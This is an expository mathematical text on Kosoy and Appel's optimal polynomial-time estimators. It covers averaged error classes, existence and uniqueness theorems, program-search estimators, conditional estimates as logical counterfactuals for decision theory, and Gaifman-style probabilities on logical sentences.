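Suppose that for some problem, the lowest squared error any program can reach in T steps is 1/log T, for all T up to 2ᵏ. (Logarithms here and below are base 2.) The lowest error is then about 0.1 for a thousand steps and about 0.05 for a million.

The two-parameter form of the theory adds a computing budget j to the size k. In this form, a competitor may take T² steps if the estimator takes T, which halves the error from 1/log T to 1/(2 log T). For k = j = T = 1,000,000, the improvement is 0.025, while 1/(j + 1) is 0.000001. As k and j grow together, the improvement exceeds every constant multiple of 1/(j + 1). So this problem has no optimal estimator if the allowed errors are those below a constant times 1/(j + 1).

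To guarantee that optimal estimators exist, the class of allowed errors has to include any accuracy an estimator could gain by raising its budget to a fixed power. This gain may be large at some budgets. For example, the error may fall to zero once there is enough time to factor a number. But the gain can't be large at most budgets, because the error of a sensible estimate starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0.

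### An average over all budgets

Kosoy and Appel therefore limit a weighted sum of the errors instead of each error separately. An error ε(k, j) is allowed if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every size k,

Σ ε(k, j)/(j log j) ≤ M log log p(k),

where the sum runs over all budgets j from 2 upwards. The right-hand side grows extremely slowly. If p(k) is k³, it is about 5M at k = 1,000 and 6M at k = 1,000,000.

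The weights 1/(j log j) add up to infinity, so an error of 0.001 at every budget is not allowed. An error of 1/log j is allowed, because the sum of 1/(j (log j)²) is finite. An error of 1/log log j is not allowed, because it tends to zero too slowly for its weighted sum to be finite.

These weights spread the budgets evenly on a doubly logarithmic scale. The value of log log j is 1 at j = 4, 2 at j = 16, 3 at j = 256 and 4 at j = 65,536, so squaring the budget always adds 1. The budgets between any two neighbours in this list have a total weight of about one half, so those from 256 to 65,536 count about as much as those from 65,536 to 4.3 billion.

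### Why the total gain is finite

Let e(t) be the lowest squared error that a program can reach with budget j, where t = log log j. This error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as t grows. Raising the budget to the power c adds s = log c to t, because log(jᶜ) = c log j. The gain at t is therefore e(t) − e(t + s), the vertical distance between the error curve and a copy of it shifted left by s.

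We now add up the gains from t = 1 to some large T. The two curves cover nearly the same area, and everything cancels except a strip of width s at each end:

∫[1, T] (e(t) − e(t + s)) dt = ∫[1, 1 + s] e(t) dt − ∫[T, T + s] e(t) dt ≤ s.

The last step holds because e is always between 0 and 1. For c = 2 we have s = 1, so the gains from squaring the budget add up to at most 1, however large T is. Squaring can therefore lower the error by 0.1 or more only on a set of values of t with total length 10 or less. The weights in the definition also measure length in t, since a small step dj in the budget changes t by about 2.08 × dj/(j log j). The existence proof in *Optimal predictor schemes* already used this shift.

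In the earlier example of the product of two random k-digit primes, suppose that no program with fewer than 10ᵏ steps can estimate the last digit of the smaller prime better than the constant 1/4, and that 10ᵏ steps are enough to find the exact answer. The error is then 3/16 below that budget and 0 from there on. Squaring the budget reduces the error only for budgets between 10^(k/2) and 10ᵏ. This interval has length 1 on the t scale, so the total gain is 3/16.

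A competitor's running time may also depend on k. Suppose it takes k³j² steps. Since k³ equals 2^(3 log k), it is at most j^(3 log k) for every j from 2 upwards, and so

k³j² ≤ j^(2 + 3 log k).

The exponent 2 + 3 log k equals log(4k³), so the shift is log log(4k³). This explains the form of the right-hand side in the definition. Dwork and Tankala's supersimulators depend on a similar argument.

### How weak the guarantee is

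An estimator that is optimal in this sense may still be useless at particular budgets. Suppose its error exceeds a competitor's by 1, the largest possible amount, whenever j is a square number (4, 9, 16, 25 and so on). The definition allows this because the weights of these budgets add up to only about 0.2.

The estimator may also be useless at every practical budget. The right-hand side of the inequality grows with k, so it allows large errors at all budgets up to a quasi-polynomial, which is a function of the form 2^((log k)ᵐ) with a fixed m, such as k^(log k) for m = 2. The double logarithm of such a budget is m log log k, so the total weight of all smaller budgets is at most a constant times log log k, which the definition permits. With m = 3 and k = 1,000, the estimator could give random answers at every budget below about 10²⁹⁸.

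As a result, any problem that a program can solve in quasi-polynomial time counts as completely certain. An estimator can return anything until its budget is large enough to solve the problem, then return the exact answer, and its total error will still be allowed. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, a forum post with early versions of the existence theorems, draws the same conclusion. Under such a class of errors, the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap between quasi-polynomial resources and the resources needed to solve the problem.

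This is also why no rule for choosing the budget from the size of the question guarantees a vanishing error. In the discussion of *Optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy adds that polynomials could perhaps replace quasi-polynomials, but only with extra assumptions about the type of computer. Kosoy also notes that quasi-polynomials grow far more slowly than exponential functions, with infinitely many levels of growth in between. The next level up from quasi-polynomials includes 2^((log k)^(log log k)).

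The definition does rule out some wasteful estimators. To find the last digit of the smaller prime, trial division needs a budget of about 10ᵏ steps to guarantee the exact answer. By Aaronson's estimate, the fastest known factoring method needs roughly 2^(k^(1/3)) steps. On the doubly logarithmic scale, the gap between these budgets is about (2/3) log k, which grows faster than any multiple of log log p(k). An estimator that answers 1/4 until trial division succeeds is therefore not optimal, since the faster method outperforms it over too wide a range of budgets.

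A stricter, monotone class rules out the isolated failures. Kosoy and Appel replace ε(k, j) with the largest error at any budget of j or more and require this new function to satisfy the inequality. An error of 1 at every square budget then counts as an error of 1 at every budget, which is not allowed. An allowed error at budget j is therefore at most a constant times log log p(k)/log log j, so for each fixed size k the error tends to zero as the budget grows.

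But the monotone class is too strict for a general existence theorem. Suppose again that the error drops from 3/16 to 0 at 10ᵏ steps. For any estimator, squaring its running time gains 3/16 at some budget where that running time is just short of 10ᵏ steps. In the monotone class this gain also counts at all lower budgets, and their total weight grows in proportion to log k. A problem of this kind would have no optimal estimator. The second existence theorem uses the monotone class to limit the errors of the program that supplies sample questions.

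Some of the earlier theorems replace an allowed error ε with √ε, which is not always allowed here. For example, an error of 1/(log log j)^1.5 is allowed, but its square root is not. The optimal estimators from the existence theorems are therefore inexploitable only up to square roots of allowed errors. *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes*, a forum post with an earlier version of the averaging class, avoids this problem. Its class requires only that the weighted average of the errors, taken up to budgets beyond every quasi-polynomial, go to zero at some minimum rate. The average of √ε is never larger than the square root of the average of ε, so √ε also meets this requirement.

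### An estimator for every problem

With the averaging class, every distributional estimation problem, however hard, has an optimal estimator that uses advice of logarithmic length.

For each size k and budget j, the estimator's advice is a program of at most log j bits (ten bits when j = 1,024). Of all programs within that length, it has the lowest average squared error on questions of size k when run for j steps. The estimator runs this program for j steps on the question x and returns the result, clipped to the range of possible answers. Kosoy and Appel consider this construction rather trivial and see defining the error class as the real difficulty.

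To prove that the estimator is optimal, we compare it with an efficient algorithm Q that also uses advice of logarithmic length. At each size and budget, Q and its advice together form a single program. Suppose this program is 500 + 2 log j bits long and takes j³ steps. At the larger budget 2⁵⁰⁰j³, programs may be up to 500 + 3 log j bits long and are allowed at least j³ steps, so this program is a candidate for the estimator's advice. The estimator's error at the larger budget is therefore no greater than Q's error at budget j. By the shift argument, the estimator's error at budget j exceeds its error at the larger budget by at most an allowed amount. It therefore exceeds Q's error at budget j by at most that amount, so the estimator is optimal.

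The argument also works for longer advice, such as polynomial-length advice. It requires that a polynomial increase in the budget can double the permitted length, as squaring j doubles log j. A fixed limit, such as 20 bits, never doubles, so the theorem does not cover estimators with constant-length advice or no advice.

If an algorithm can compute the true answers and the distribution of questions, it can compute the estimator's advice, which is the best program for each size and time limit, by trying every candidate on every question. For other problems, such as judging the truth of random sentences of arithmetic, the advice may be uncomputable.

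### Questions that come with their answers

An estimator doesn't need this advice if it can test the candidate programs itself, which requires questions with known answers. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam in which the examiner knows answers that the students can't easily find, although the examiner may have no more computing power than they do. For example, an examiner who multiplies two primes knows the factors of the product without being any better at factoring than the students.

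A problem is samplable if an efficient program, the sampler, can produce random pairs (x, t) in which the questions x follow the distribution Dₖ and the average of t for each question is the true answer f(x), both up to an allowed error. Hard-core bits are samplable, as we have seen. So are quadratic residues, because the sampler can choose the two primes first and then use them to check any number it draws.

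Many problems are not obviously samplable. One example is deciding whether a random logical formula has a satisfying assignment. An examiner can easily construct some formulas around a hidden assignment and others around a contradiction, but these may look quite different from random formulas. If he draws a formula at random, he may not know the answer.

*Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* compares samplable problems with NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that an efficient program can check. The sampler's coin tosses serve as the proof, because anyone can repeat the run with the same tosses and check the answer. This comparison assumes that the sampled answers are correct, or nearly so, as the post requires. The paper's theorem requires only that the answers be right on average, in which case one run proves little. For example, a single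 satisfying assignment does not prove that 30% of all assignments satisfy a formula.

### The search for the best program

If a problem is samplable, it has an optimal estimator that uses the same advice as the sampler. In particular, if the sampler is an ordinary program, the estimator is one too. Ignoring constant factors, the estimator does the following when it receives a question x and a budget j:

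1. It runs the sampler (log j)² times to obtain that many questions with answers.
2. It lists all programs of up to log j bits.
3. It runs each program for j steps on every sampled question and averages the squared differences between the program's outputs and the sampled answers.
4. It chooses the program with the lowest average.
5. It runs this program for j steps on x and returns the result.

At j = 1,024, for example, there are 1,024 ten-bit programs to run on 100 sampled pairs. Running each program for 1,024 steps on every pair takes 1,024 × 100 × 1,024 steps, or about 10⁸. Including shorter programs roughly doubles the total. In general, the search takes about j²(log j)² steps plus the time for sampling, so it is efficient by the theory's definition.

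The sampled answers may be noisy, but this noise doesn't favour any program. If h is a program's output, then

E[(h − t)²] = E[(h − f)²] + E[(f − t)²].

The cross term vanishes because t equals f on average for each question. The last term is the same for all programs, so it does not change their ranking. Suppose that 30% of assignments satisfy a formula, and the sampler tries one random assignment, setting t to 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A program that answers 0.3 has an average squared difference of 0.21 from t, even though it is exactly right. A program that answers 0.5 has an average of 0.25, and the additional 0.04 is its true squared error.

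A poor program may still have a low measured error by luck. Let L = log j, and assume all answers lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, the chance that a program's measured error is too low by more than 1/√L is at most e^(−2L). There are about 2 × 2ᴸ programs, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2 × (2/e²)ᴸ, or about four in a million for L = 10. The best program's measured error is just as unlikely to be too high by more than 1/√L. The chosen program's true error is therefore almost certainly within 2/√L of the lowest possible.

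| Longest program (bits) | Budget j | Sampled pairs | Steps for the search | Margin 2/√L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10⁸ | 0.63 |
| 20 | 10⁶ | 400 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁶⁰²⁸ | 0.02 |

For a yes-or-no question, the constant answer 1/2 has an error of 1/4, so a margin above 1/4 is useless. The margin falls below 1/4 only when the search includes programs of more than 64 bits, which takes more than 10⁴² steps. The theorem still holds because the averaging class allows an error of 1/√(log j), which a class based on 1/(j + 1) would not allow.

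More samples would narrow the margin considerably. The version in *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* tests each program on jk pairs instead of (log j)². At j = 1,024 and k = 100, this is about 100,000 pairs, so chance typically changes a measured error by at most 0.003, and the search takes about 10¹¹ steps. But adding samples doesn't reduce the number of programs, which doubles with each additional bit of length.

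The search also covers competing programs with advice, since a program with ten bits of advice is just a program ten bits longer. An estimator with no advice can therefore match every efficient algorithm with advice of logarithmic length.

For samplable problems with this class of errors, the search also removes the main obstacle to explicit constructions, having to prove that no efficient algorithm does better. We can already write down an optimal estimator for the last digit of the smaller prime without knowing whether factoring is hard. If a fast factoring program exists, the search will select it, or something about as accurate, at large enough budgets. If no efficient algorithm can learn anything about the digit, the estimates will stay close to 1/4 until the budget is large enough for slower methods. The theorem guarantees that the estimator is optimal in either case, but we can't use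 it to predict the estimates.

### Levin search and learning from examples

The search is a variation on an algorithm that Leonid Levin described in the 1970s. Levin's universal search looks for solutions that an efficient program can check, such as the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs until it finds a correct solution. If some program of 100 bits can find the solution, the search takes at most about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as that program, plus the time for checking. This factor does not depend on the size of the number, so the search is as fast as any other method up to a polynomial.

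Levin's algorithm can check whether it has solved the question it is working on, and it runs until it finds a solution. An estimate such as 0.24 for a single yes-or-no question can't be checked this way, so Kosoy and Appel's search has to score each program on other questions, and it stops at a fixed time. Kosoy and Appel also mention a third approach, by Boaz Barak, for yes-or-no problems that have an instance checker, which is an efficient program that tests a supposed solver's answer to a question by running the solver on further questions.

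The search is also related to agnostic PAC learning, a branch of machine learning theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives random examples and chooses a rule from a given set. "Agnostic" means that none of the rules needs to be correct. The learner only has to find, with high probability, a rule that is almost as accurate as the best in the set. One method, called empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the rule with the fewest or smallest errors on the examples.

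For a finite set of rules, the number of examples this takes is roughly the logarithm of the number of rules, divided by the square of the permitted margin. Kosoy and Appel's search covers about 2j programs with a margin of about 1/√(log j), hence the (log j)² examples. Learning theory usually treats examples as scarce and the set of rules as fixed. Here the sampler provides as many examples as we have time for, and the set of rules grows with the budget.

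### Problems that no ordinary program can estimate optimally

Neither existence theorem provides uniform optimal estimators for all problems, and some problems have none. The proof that some have none starts from the fact that uniform optimal estimators also match estimators that use a constant amount of advice.

Suppose a competitor Q receives at most three bits of advice at each size. There are 15 possible advice strings, including the empty one, and building each into Q gives 15 programs that need no advice. A uniform optimal estimator P does at least as well as each of these programs, up to an allowed error. At every size Q behaves like one of them, so P's error exceeds Q's by at most the sum of the 15 allowed errors, which is itself allowed. The same argument works for any fixed number of bits. It fails for advice of logarithmic length, because the number of possible strings grows without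 limit as the size increases.

In some problems, the answer depends only on the size of the question. For example, suppose the only question of size k is a string of k ones, and the answer is 1 if the k-th program on some list halts and 0 if it runs forever. An estimator given one bit of advice at each size can answer exactly. By the argument above, a uniform optimal estimator would have to match that estimator, so its squared error would have to be an allowed error.

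If the allowed errors must vanish as k grows, this is impossible. From some size onwards, the squared error would be below 1/4, so the estimator's average output over its coin tosses would be less than 1/2 away from the truth. We could calculate this average by trying every sequence of coin tosses, and round it to 0 or 1. The result would be correct for all but finitely many sizes, and we could store the exceptions in a table. An ordinary program would then decide for every k whether the k-th program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The problem therefore has no uniform optimal estimator, although it has a perfect one with one bit of advice.

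This is consistent with the theorem about samplable problems. No ordinary program can be the sampler, because it would have to determine whether the k-th program halts. A sampler with one bit of advice can produce the question together with its answer, and the theorem then gives an optimal estimator that uses the same bit.

The averaging class needs an extra step, because an estimator can be wrong at many budgets and still have an allowed error. Kosoy and Appel construct a program that chooses a budget j at random, with probability proportional to 1/(j log j), and then rounds the estimate that P gives at that budget. The largest possible budget is 2^((log p(k))ᵐ). The total weight of all budgets is at least about m/2 times log log p(k), while the weight of those with a wrong answer is at most a constant times log log p(k). For large enough m, the program therefore answers correctly with probability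 at least 2/3, even with small errors in choosing the budget.

So under the averaging class, a problem of this kind has a uniform optimal estimator only if a randomised program can decide the set of sizes with answer 1 in quasi-polynomial time. This rules out problems where that set is undecidable or can be decided only very slowly.

Pseudo-invertible reductions extend these negative results to other problems. If a problem has no uniform inexploitable estimator, neither does any problem it reduces to in this way. The universal problem for SampNP therefore has no such estimator if NP contains a yes-or-no problem whose answer depends only on the size of the input and that no randomised program can solve in quasi-polynomial time. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel consider it unlikely that the universal problem has a uniform optimal estimator. Like every other problem, it does have an optimal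 estimator with advice of logarithmic length. Whether it has one with advice of constant length is unknown.

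## Uniqueness, and conditioning on something false

Two researchers could build optimal estimators for the same problem in different ways, one using theorems from number theory and the other searching through short programs. If their estimates differed widely, we could hardly call either one the probability of a fact. Kosoy and Appel prove that the estimates must nearly agree on average. A stronger version of the result covers estimates that rest on a false assumption, provided that no efficient algorithm can easily tell that the assumption is false.

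### Two estimators for one problem

Let P₁ and P₂ be estimators for f, both inexploitable up to ε and with outputs between 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm can run both and subtract, so P₁ − P₂ is a valid test against either of them. We can write its square as

(P₁ − P₂)² = (P₁ − f)(P₁ − P₂) − (P₂ − f)(P₁ − P₂).

On average, each term on the right is at most ε in size, so E[(P₁ − P₂)²] ≤ 2ε. With ε = 0.0001, the estimates typically differ by 0.014 or less, and they differ by more than 0.1 on at most 2% of the questions.

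A similar bound holds if we know only that both estimators are optimal up to ε. The squared error of (P₁ + P₂)/2 is lower than the mean of their two squared errors by exactly a quarter of E[(P₁ − P₂)²]. Neither P₁ nor P₂ can be worse than (P₁ + P₂)/2 by more than ε, so E[(P₁ − P₂)²] is at most 4ε. The constants 0.49 and 0.51 reach this bound for a hard-core bit, since each has an excess error of 0.0001 and their squared difference is 0.0004.

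The agreement holds only on average, so two optimal estimators may give 0 and 0.9 for the plate 7614829. It also requires both estimators to have the same resource bound. Suppose a function is easy to invert only with the right key for each size. The optimal estimate of a hard-core bit is then 1/2 without advice, and the bit itself when the keys are given as advice. The estimates differ by 1/2 on every question, and the proof of agreement doesn't apply because a test without advice cannot run the second estimator. With the averaging class of errors, two optimal estimators can also differ greatly at every budget below a quasi-polynomial.

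### Assuming something false

Let M be a property that a share α of the questions have, and let c be an estimate for B given M. We judge c only on the questions where M is true, and the uniqueness result applies to those questions. Where M is false, classical logic gives no definite answer to "would B hold if M did?", because a false assumption implies every statement, including both B and its negation. In classical probability, the conditional probability for such a question is 0/0.

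Kosoy and Appel show that if M always has a substantial estimated probability, two good conditional estimators can't give unrelated answers, even where M is false. The forum post *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* gives an earlier form of the theorem and describes it as stability on counterfactual conditions.

To see why it holds, let c₁ and c₂ be two estimates for B given M, both inexploitable up to ε/α on the questions where M is true. By uniqueness, their squared difference averages at most 2ε/α over those questions. Since they make up a share α of the total, E[M(c₁ − c₂)²] ≤ 2ε over all questions. Now let p be an estimate for M that is inexploitable up to ε. An efficient algorithm can compute (c₁ − c₂)², which makes it a test against p, so replacing M with p changes the average by at most ε:

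E[p(c₁ − c₂)²] ≤ 3ε.

If p is never below some positive number β, then E[(c₁ − c₂)²] ≤ 3ε/β. This average includes the questions for which M is false.

Suppose c₁ and c₂ agreed wherever M was true and disagreed wherever it was false. Then anyone could detect that M was false by running both programs and comparing the results. An inexploitable p would have to be close to 0 on the questions where M was false, which contradicts the assumption that p is at least β.

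### A hard-core bit that is 0

Let f be a one-to-one one-way function. Someone chooses three random k-bit strings x, y and y′, publishes f(x), y and y′, and announces whether the inner-product bits x·y and x·y′ are equal. The announcement hardly makes x easier to find, because anyone could guess the announcement correctly half the time. The best efficient estimate for each inner-product bit is therefore still 1/2.

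Suppose x = 1011, y = 0100 and y′ = 0010. (Real strings would have to be much longer.) Then x·y is 0, x·y′ is 1, and the announcement is "different". The published values determine x, so assuming that x·y is 1 contradicts a mathematical fact. But the quotient rule still gives an estimate for x·y′ under that assumption. Given the announcement "different", the estimate for "both bits are 1" is 0 and the estimate for "x·y is 1" is 1/2, so the conditional estimate is 0/(1/2) = 0, meaning that x·y′ would be 0 if x·y were 1.

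| x·y | x·y′ | Announcement | Estimate for x·y′ = 1, given x·y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | equal | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | different | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | equal | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | different | 0 |

In the last two rows the assumption is false, and the conditional estimate is the opposite of the actual value of x·y′, but it is still the right estimate for the conditional question. To answer differently in these rows but not in the first two, a program would have to detect when x·y is 0, which no efficient program can do. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 1/2, the average squared difference between two conditional estimators is at most 0.0006 over all questions. Over the half of the questions where x·y is 0, it is at most 0.0012, so a typical difference is 0.035 or less.

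### When the falsehood becomes visible

The bound on E[p(c₁ − c₂)²] weights each squared disagreement by p, so c₁ and c₂ can differ by any amount where p is 0. For example, if M is "the Jacobi symbol of x is +1" and B is "x is a quadratic residue modulo N", then p is 0 when the symbol is −1. One estimator could give 1/2 when the symbol is +1 and 0 when it is −1, while another could give 1/2 and 1. Both are optimal for the conditional problem under the quadratic residuosity assumption, but they differ by 1 on half of all questions.

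More computing time can also leave "what if x·y were 1?" without a definite answer, because the estimate for that assumption can fall to 0. In about 2ᵏ steps, a program can try every possible x and find that x·y is 0. For the four-bit strings above, this takes only 16 attempts.

Between these extremes, the loss depends on how quickly p shrinks. For instance, if p is at least 1/k, the bound becomes 3kε, which is still negligible if ε is negligible.

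### Supposing that a program had chosen differently

Anyone who applies decision theory to a computer program has to make assumptions of this kind. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a critique of such counterfactuals, describes a robot that learns its own source code, A, and believes it can take either action X or action Y. It takes X. Later it simulates A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A outputs X. The output of A on those observations is a mathematical fact, so asking what would have happened if the robot had taken Y means supposing something mathematically false.

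Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible assumption a counterpossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI argue that a decision theory for intelligent systems that are part of their own environment needs such conditionals. They discuss two attempts, one based on graphical models and the other on searching for proofs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they name "logical counterfactuals" as a promising direction for research.

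Conditional estimates are another way to formalise them. Informally, in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent should choose the output with the highest expected utility given that its program produces that output. We can let M be "this program outputs Y" and estimate the utility given M.

In January 2016 Kosoy extended this idea to programs that toss coins, for which M is neither true nor false. Such a program takes each action a with some probability pₐ. Dividing the average of u × pₐ by the average of pₐ, where u is the utility, is the wrong way to evaluate an action. If there is only one possible world, with fixed values of u and pₐ, the result is u for every action, as if the choice made no difference.

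Kosoy instead fits a linear regression. It assigns a value to each action so that the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities of the actions, comes as close as possible to the utility. Suppose an agent with two actions considers two worlds equally likely:

| | Probability of action a | Probability of action b | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| World 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 |

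Dividing the averages gives 6.7 for a and 5 for b. The regression gives 10 for a and 0 for b, which reproduces both utilities (0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.4 × 10 = 4). The two methods give the same values for a program that tosses no coins.

To find these values, we average the products of the action probabilities, arrange the averages in a matrix and invert it. Kosoy proves that we can replace the averages with inexploitable estimates, which gives a matrix version of the quotient rule. There is also a uniqueness theorem, by which two solutions must be close on average over all questions if the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is at least 1/γ. (Eigenvalues measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and a matrix with an eigenvalue of 0 has no inverse.) This condition replaces the lower bound on p.

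The allowed error grows by a large factor, γ⁵. In the example with two worlds, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.076, so γ is about 13 and γ⁵ is nearly 400,000. If only one world is possible, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and infinitely many pairs of values fit equally well. A corollary shows that the regression recovers the true value of each action when those values are easy to compute accurately, but the corollary requires even smaller errors.

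### Estimators that estimate one another

*Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, another of Kosoy's posts, avoids false assumptions by using causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent rates each action by inserting it into a model of the situation and leaving the other agents' behaviour unchanged.

The setting is a family of games with the same players and possible actions. A random question x specifies the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. Each player has an estimator that receives x and an action and estimates the payoff. The true payoff depends on the other players' actions, which depend on their own estimators, so each estimator helps determine the right answers for the others. The post calls such a collection of problems a reflective system, and a matching collection of estimators an optimal predictor system.

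With a single player, there is no self-reference. Suppose the player has m actions and estimators for their payoffs that are inexploitable up to ε. For any efficient strategy, the test "does the strategy choose action a?" can gain at most ε against the estimator for a, so the strategy's average payoff is within mε of its average estimated payoff. This also holds for the strategy that chooses the action with the highest estimate. No efficient strategy has a higher average estimated payoff, so none can beat this strategy's true average payoff by more than 2mε. The post assumes only that the estimators are optimal, so the bound on the loss grows to the order of √ε.

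With several players, the theorem gives a bounded form of Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the bounded form, the alternative strategies must run on a smaller budget. A player averages over budgets up to 2^((log k)^φ), where φ is a growing function of k, and competes with strategies whose budgets have a smaller power of φ, such as √φ, in place of φ. The possible gain from switching is at most a constant times some negative power of φ, so it vanishes slowly if φ grows slowly.

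A set of mutually accurate estimates may not exist if each player acts on one fixed estimate per action. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 1 if both choose heads, 1/2 if both choose tails and 0 otherwise, and the second gets 1 minus that amount. If the first player always chooses heads, the second should choose tails. The first should then switch to tails, the second to heads, and the first back to heads. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads a third of the time. Breaking exact ties with a fair coin would not give this proportion.

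The general existence theorem for predictor systems deals with this by making the advice random, so the estimates can vary. Fixed advice is enough if the players respond smoothly to the estimates. Such players, which the post calls thermalizers, choose each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/T), where u is the estimated payoff and T is a "temperature". With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, a thermalizer chooses the better action two thirds of the time when T = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time when T = 0.01. The result requires that all players have the same φ and that 1/T grow more slowly than the fourth root of φ.

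A reader of the post found the theorems hard to follow but thought the approach better than reflective oracles, an earlier, uncomputable device for programs that reason about one another. The reader expected that reaching equilibrium would take resources exponential in the size of the game. Kosoy replied that the number of actions is constant here and that the difficulty comes from working out the payoffs. Kosoy added that even for larger games, a known algorithm finds approximate equilibria faster than exponentially, in time roughly n^(log n/δ²) for n actions and an error of δ.

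Causal reasoning also limits what the players can achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two identical programs that evaluate each option by changing their own action and holding the other's fixed will both defect, even though their outputs must match. Kosoy said in the discussion that the next step was a decision rule based on logical counterfactuals.

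### Whether these are the right counterfactuals

A conditional estimate may be well determined and still be the wrong one to act on. In an example from *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, we guess that a coin will land heads, and it does. If we ask what would have happened had we guessed tails, we should keep the coin fixed and conclude that we would have been wrong. But we could instead keep fixed whether the guess matches the coin, and conclude that the coin would have landed tails. A causal model implies that the coin stays fixed, whereas a joint probability distribution doesn't determine which to keep fixed. According to the same post, nobody had yet formalised a concept of counterfactuals for logical uncertainty that specifies this.

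The uniqueness theorem does not remove the objection. In the example with two hard-core bits, the conditional estimate keeps the announcement fixed and reverses x·y′. But if the person had chosen a different y, with x·y = 1, x·y′ would have stayed the same and the announcement would have changed. The estimate gives the wrong counterfactual for someone choosing y because it keeps fixed the information available to an efficient program, which need not be what the decision leaves unchanged.

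Actions that an agent almost never takes pose another difficulty. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that every action has a positive probability. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* shows how this can fail. In its example, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small prize in an open one. If the agent normally takes only the closed box, the predictor fills it, and the agent gets both prizes on the rare occasions when it randomly takes both boxes. Taking both therefore looks better, so the agent starts to do it regularly, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The post proposes a more predictable kind of exploration for logical inductors, but its author later added a note saying that the post has major flaws.

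Kosoy's regression handles this case better if the agent is unsure of its own tendencies. Suppose the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. In one world, the closed box is full and the agent takes only that box 99.9% of the time. In another, the closed box is empty and the agent takes only that box 0.1% of the time. The regression then values taking one box at about a million dollars and taking both at about zero, because it compares tendencies rather than individual random choices.

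But an efficient estimator can simulate an agent that runs in polynomial time, so an optimal estimate of the agent's action must be almost certain on nearly all questions. For the actions the agent does not take, the estimate is close to 0 and the uniqueness theorem gives no useful bound. Making the agent toss coins doesn't help if the estimator can work out the agent's probabilities, because the matrix in the regression then has an eigenvalue close to 0. The conditionals are determined only while the estimator has too little time to predict the agent. Once the robot has finished simulating its own code, its estimates for what would have followed action Y can take any value.

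## Other ways to give mathematical statements probabilities

An optimal estimator covers one family of questions at a time. Several other theories give a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including the unbounded statements that Kosoy and Appel have doubts about. Another theory estimates single quantities from explicit arguments. We can compare the theories by what receives a probability, which laws hold exactly, how much computation it takes to produce the numbers, and what makes the numbers good.

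### Exact laws for every sentence

The logician Haim Gaifman developed a theory of probabilities for the sentences of a formal logic in 1964. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend it to higher-order logic, which can also express statements about functions and properties. In their theory, a probability is a function μ that gives every sentence a non-negative number and meets two conditions:

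- If a sentence is true under every interpretation of its symbols, its probability is 1.
- If no interpretation makes both φ and ψ true, then μ(φ or ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

The other familiar laws follow exactly. For example, if φ implies ψ, then ψ is equivalent to "φ, or ψ without φ". So μ(ψ) is μ(φ) plus a non-negative number, and can't be smaller than μ(φ).

These two conditions do not determine how the probability of a general statement depends on its instances. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that every whole number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers from 0 to n have it. Hutter and colleagues add the Cournot condition, which requires every sentence that is true in some suitable interpretation to have positive probability.

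The Cournot condition can't be extended to all interpretations, because it would then contradict the Gaifman condition. If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the sentence "the axioms of arithmetic hold, and some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them" is true in some unusual interpretation, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The extended Cournot condition would therefore give it a positive probability. But the axioms rule out each particular number, so the Gaifman condition gives it a probability of 0.

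Together, the two conditions allow a reasoner to learn general statements from examples. After n confirming instances, the probability of the general statement is

μ(all instances) / μ(first n instances).

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator fall towards the numerator, and the Cournot condition keeps the numerator above 0, so the ratio approaches 1. Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to "all ravens are black" and otherwise treats the colour of each raven as a fair coin toss. After ten black ravens, the probability that all are black is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1024), or about 99%. Hutter and colleagues point out that if he simply treated every raven as a coin toss, he would remain certain that a non-black raven exists, no matter how many black ones he saw.

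If the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1 and the Gaifman condition holds, exact laws of probability give every statement of ordinary arithmetic its classical value, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For example, the axioms imply that 7614829 = 271 × 28099, so "7614829 is prime" has probability 0. They also settle whether any particular even number is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, every instance has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. We can repeat this argument for statements with any number of phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". No program can compute these probabilities, or even approach them by revising its guesses forever.

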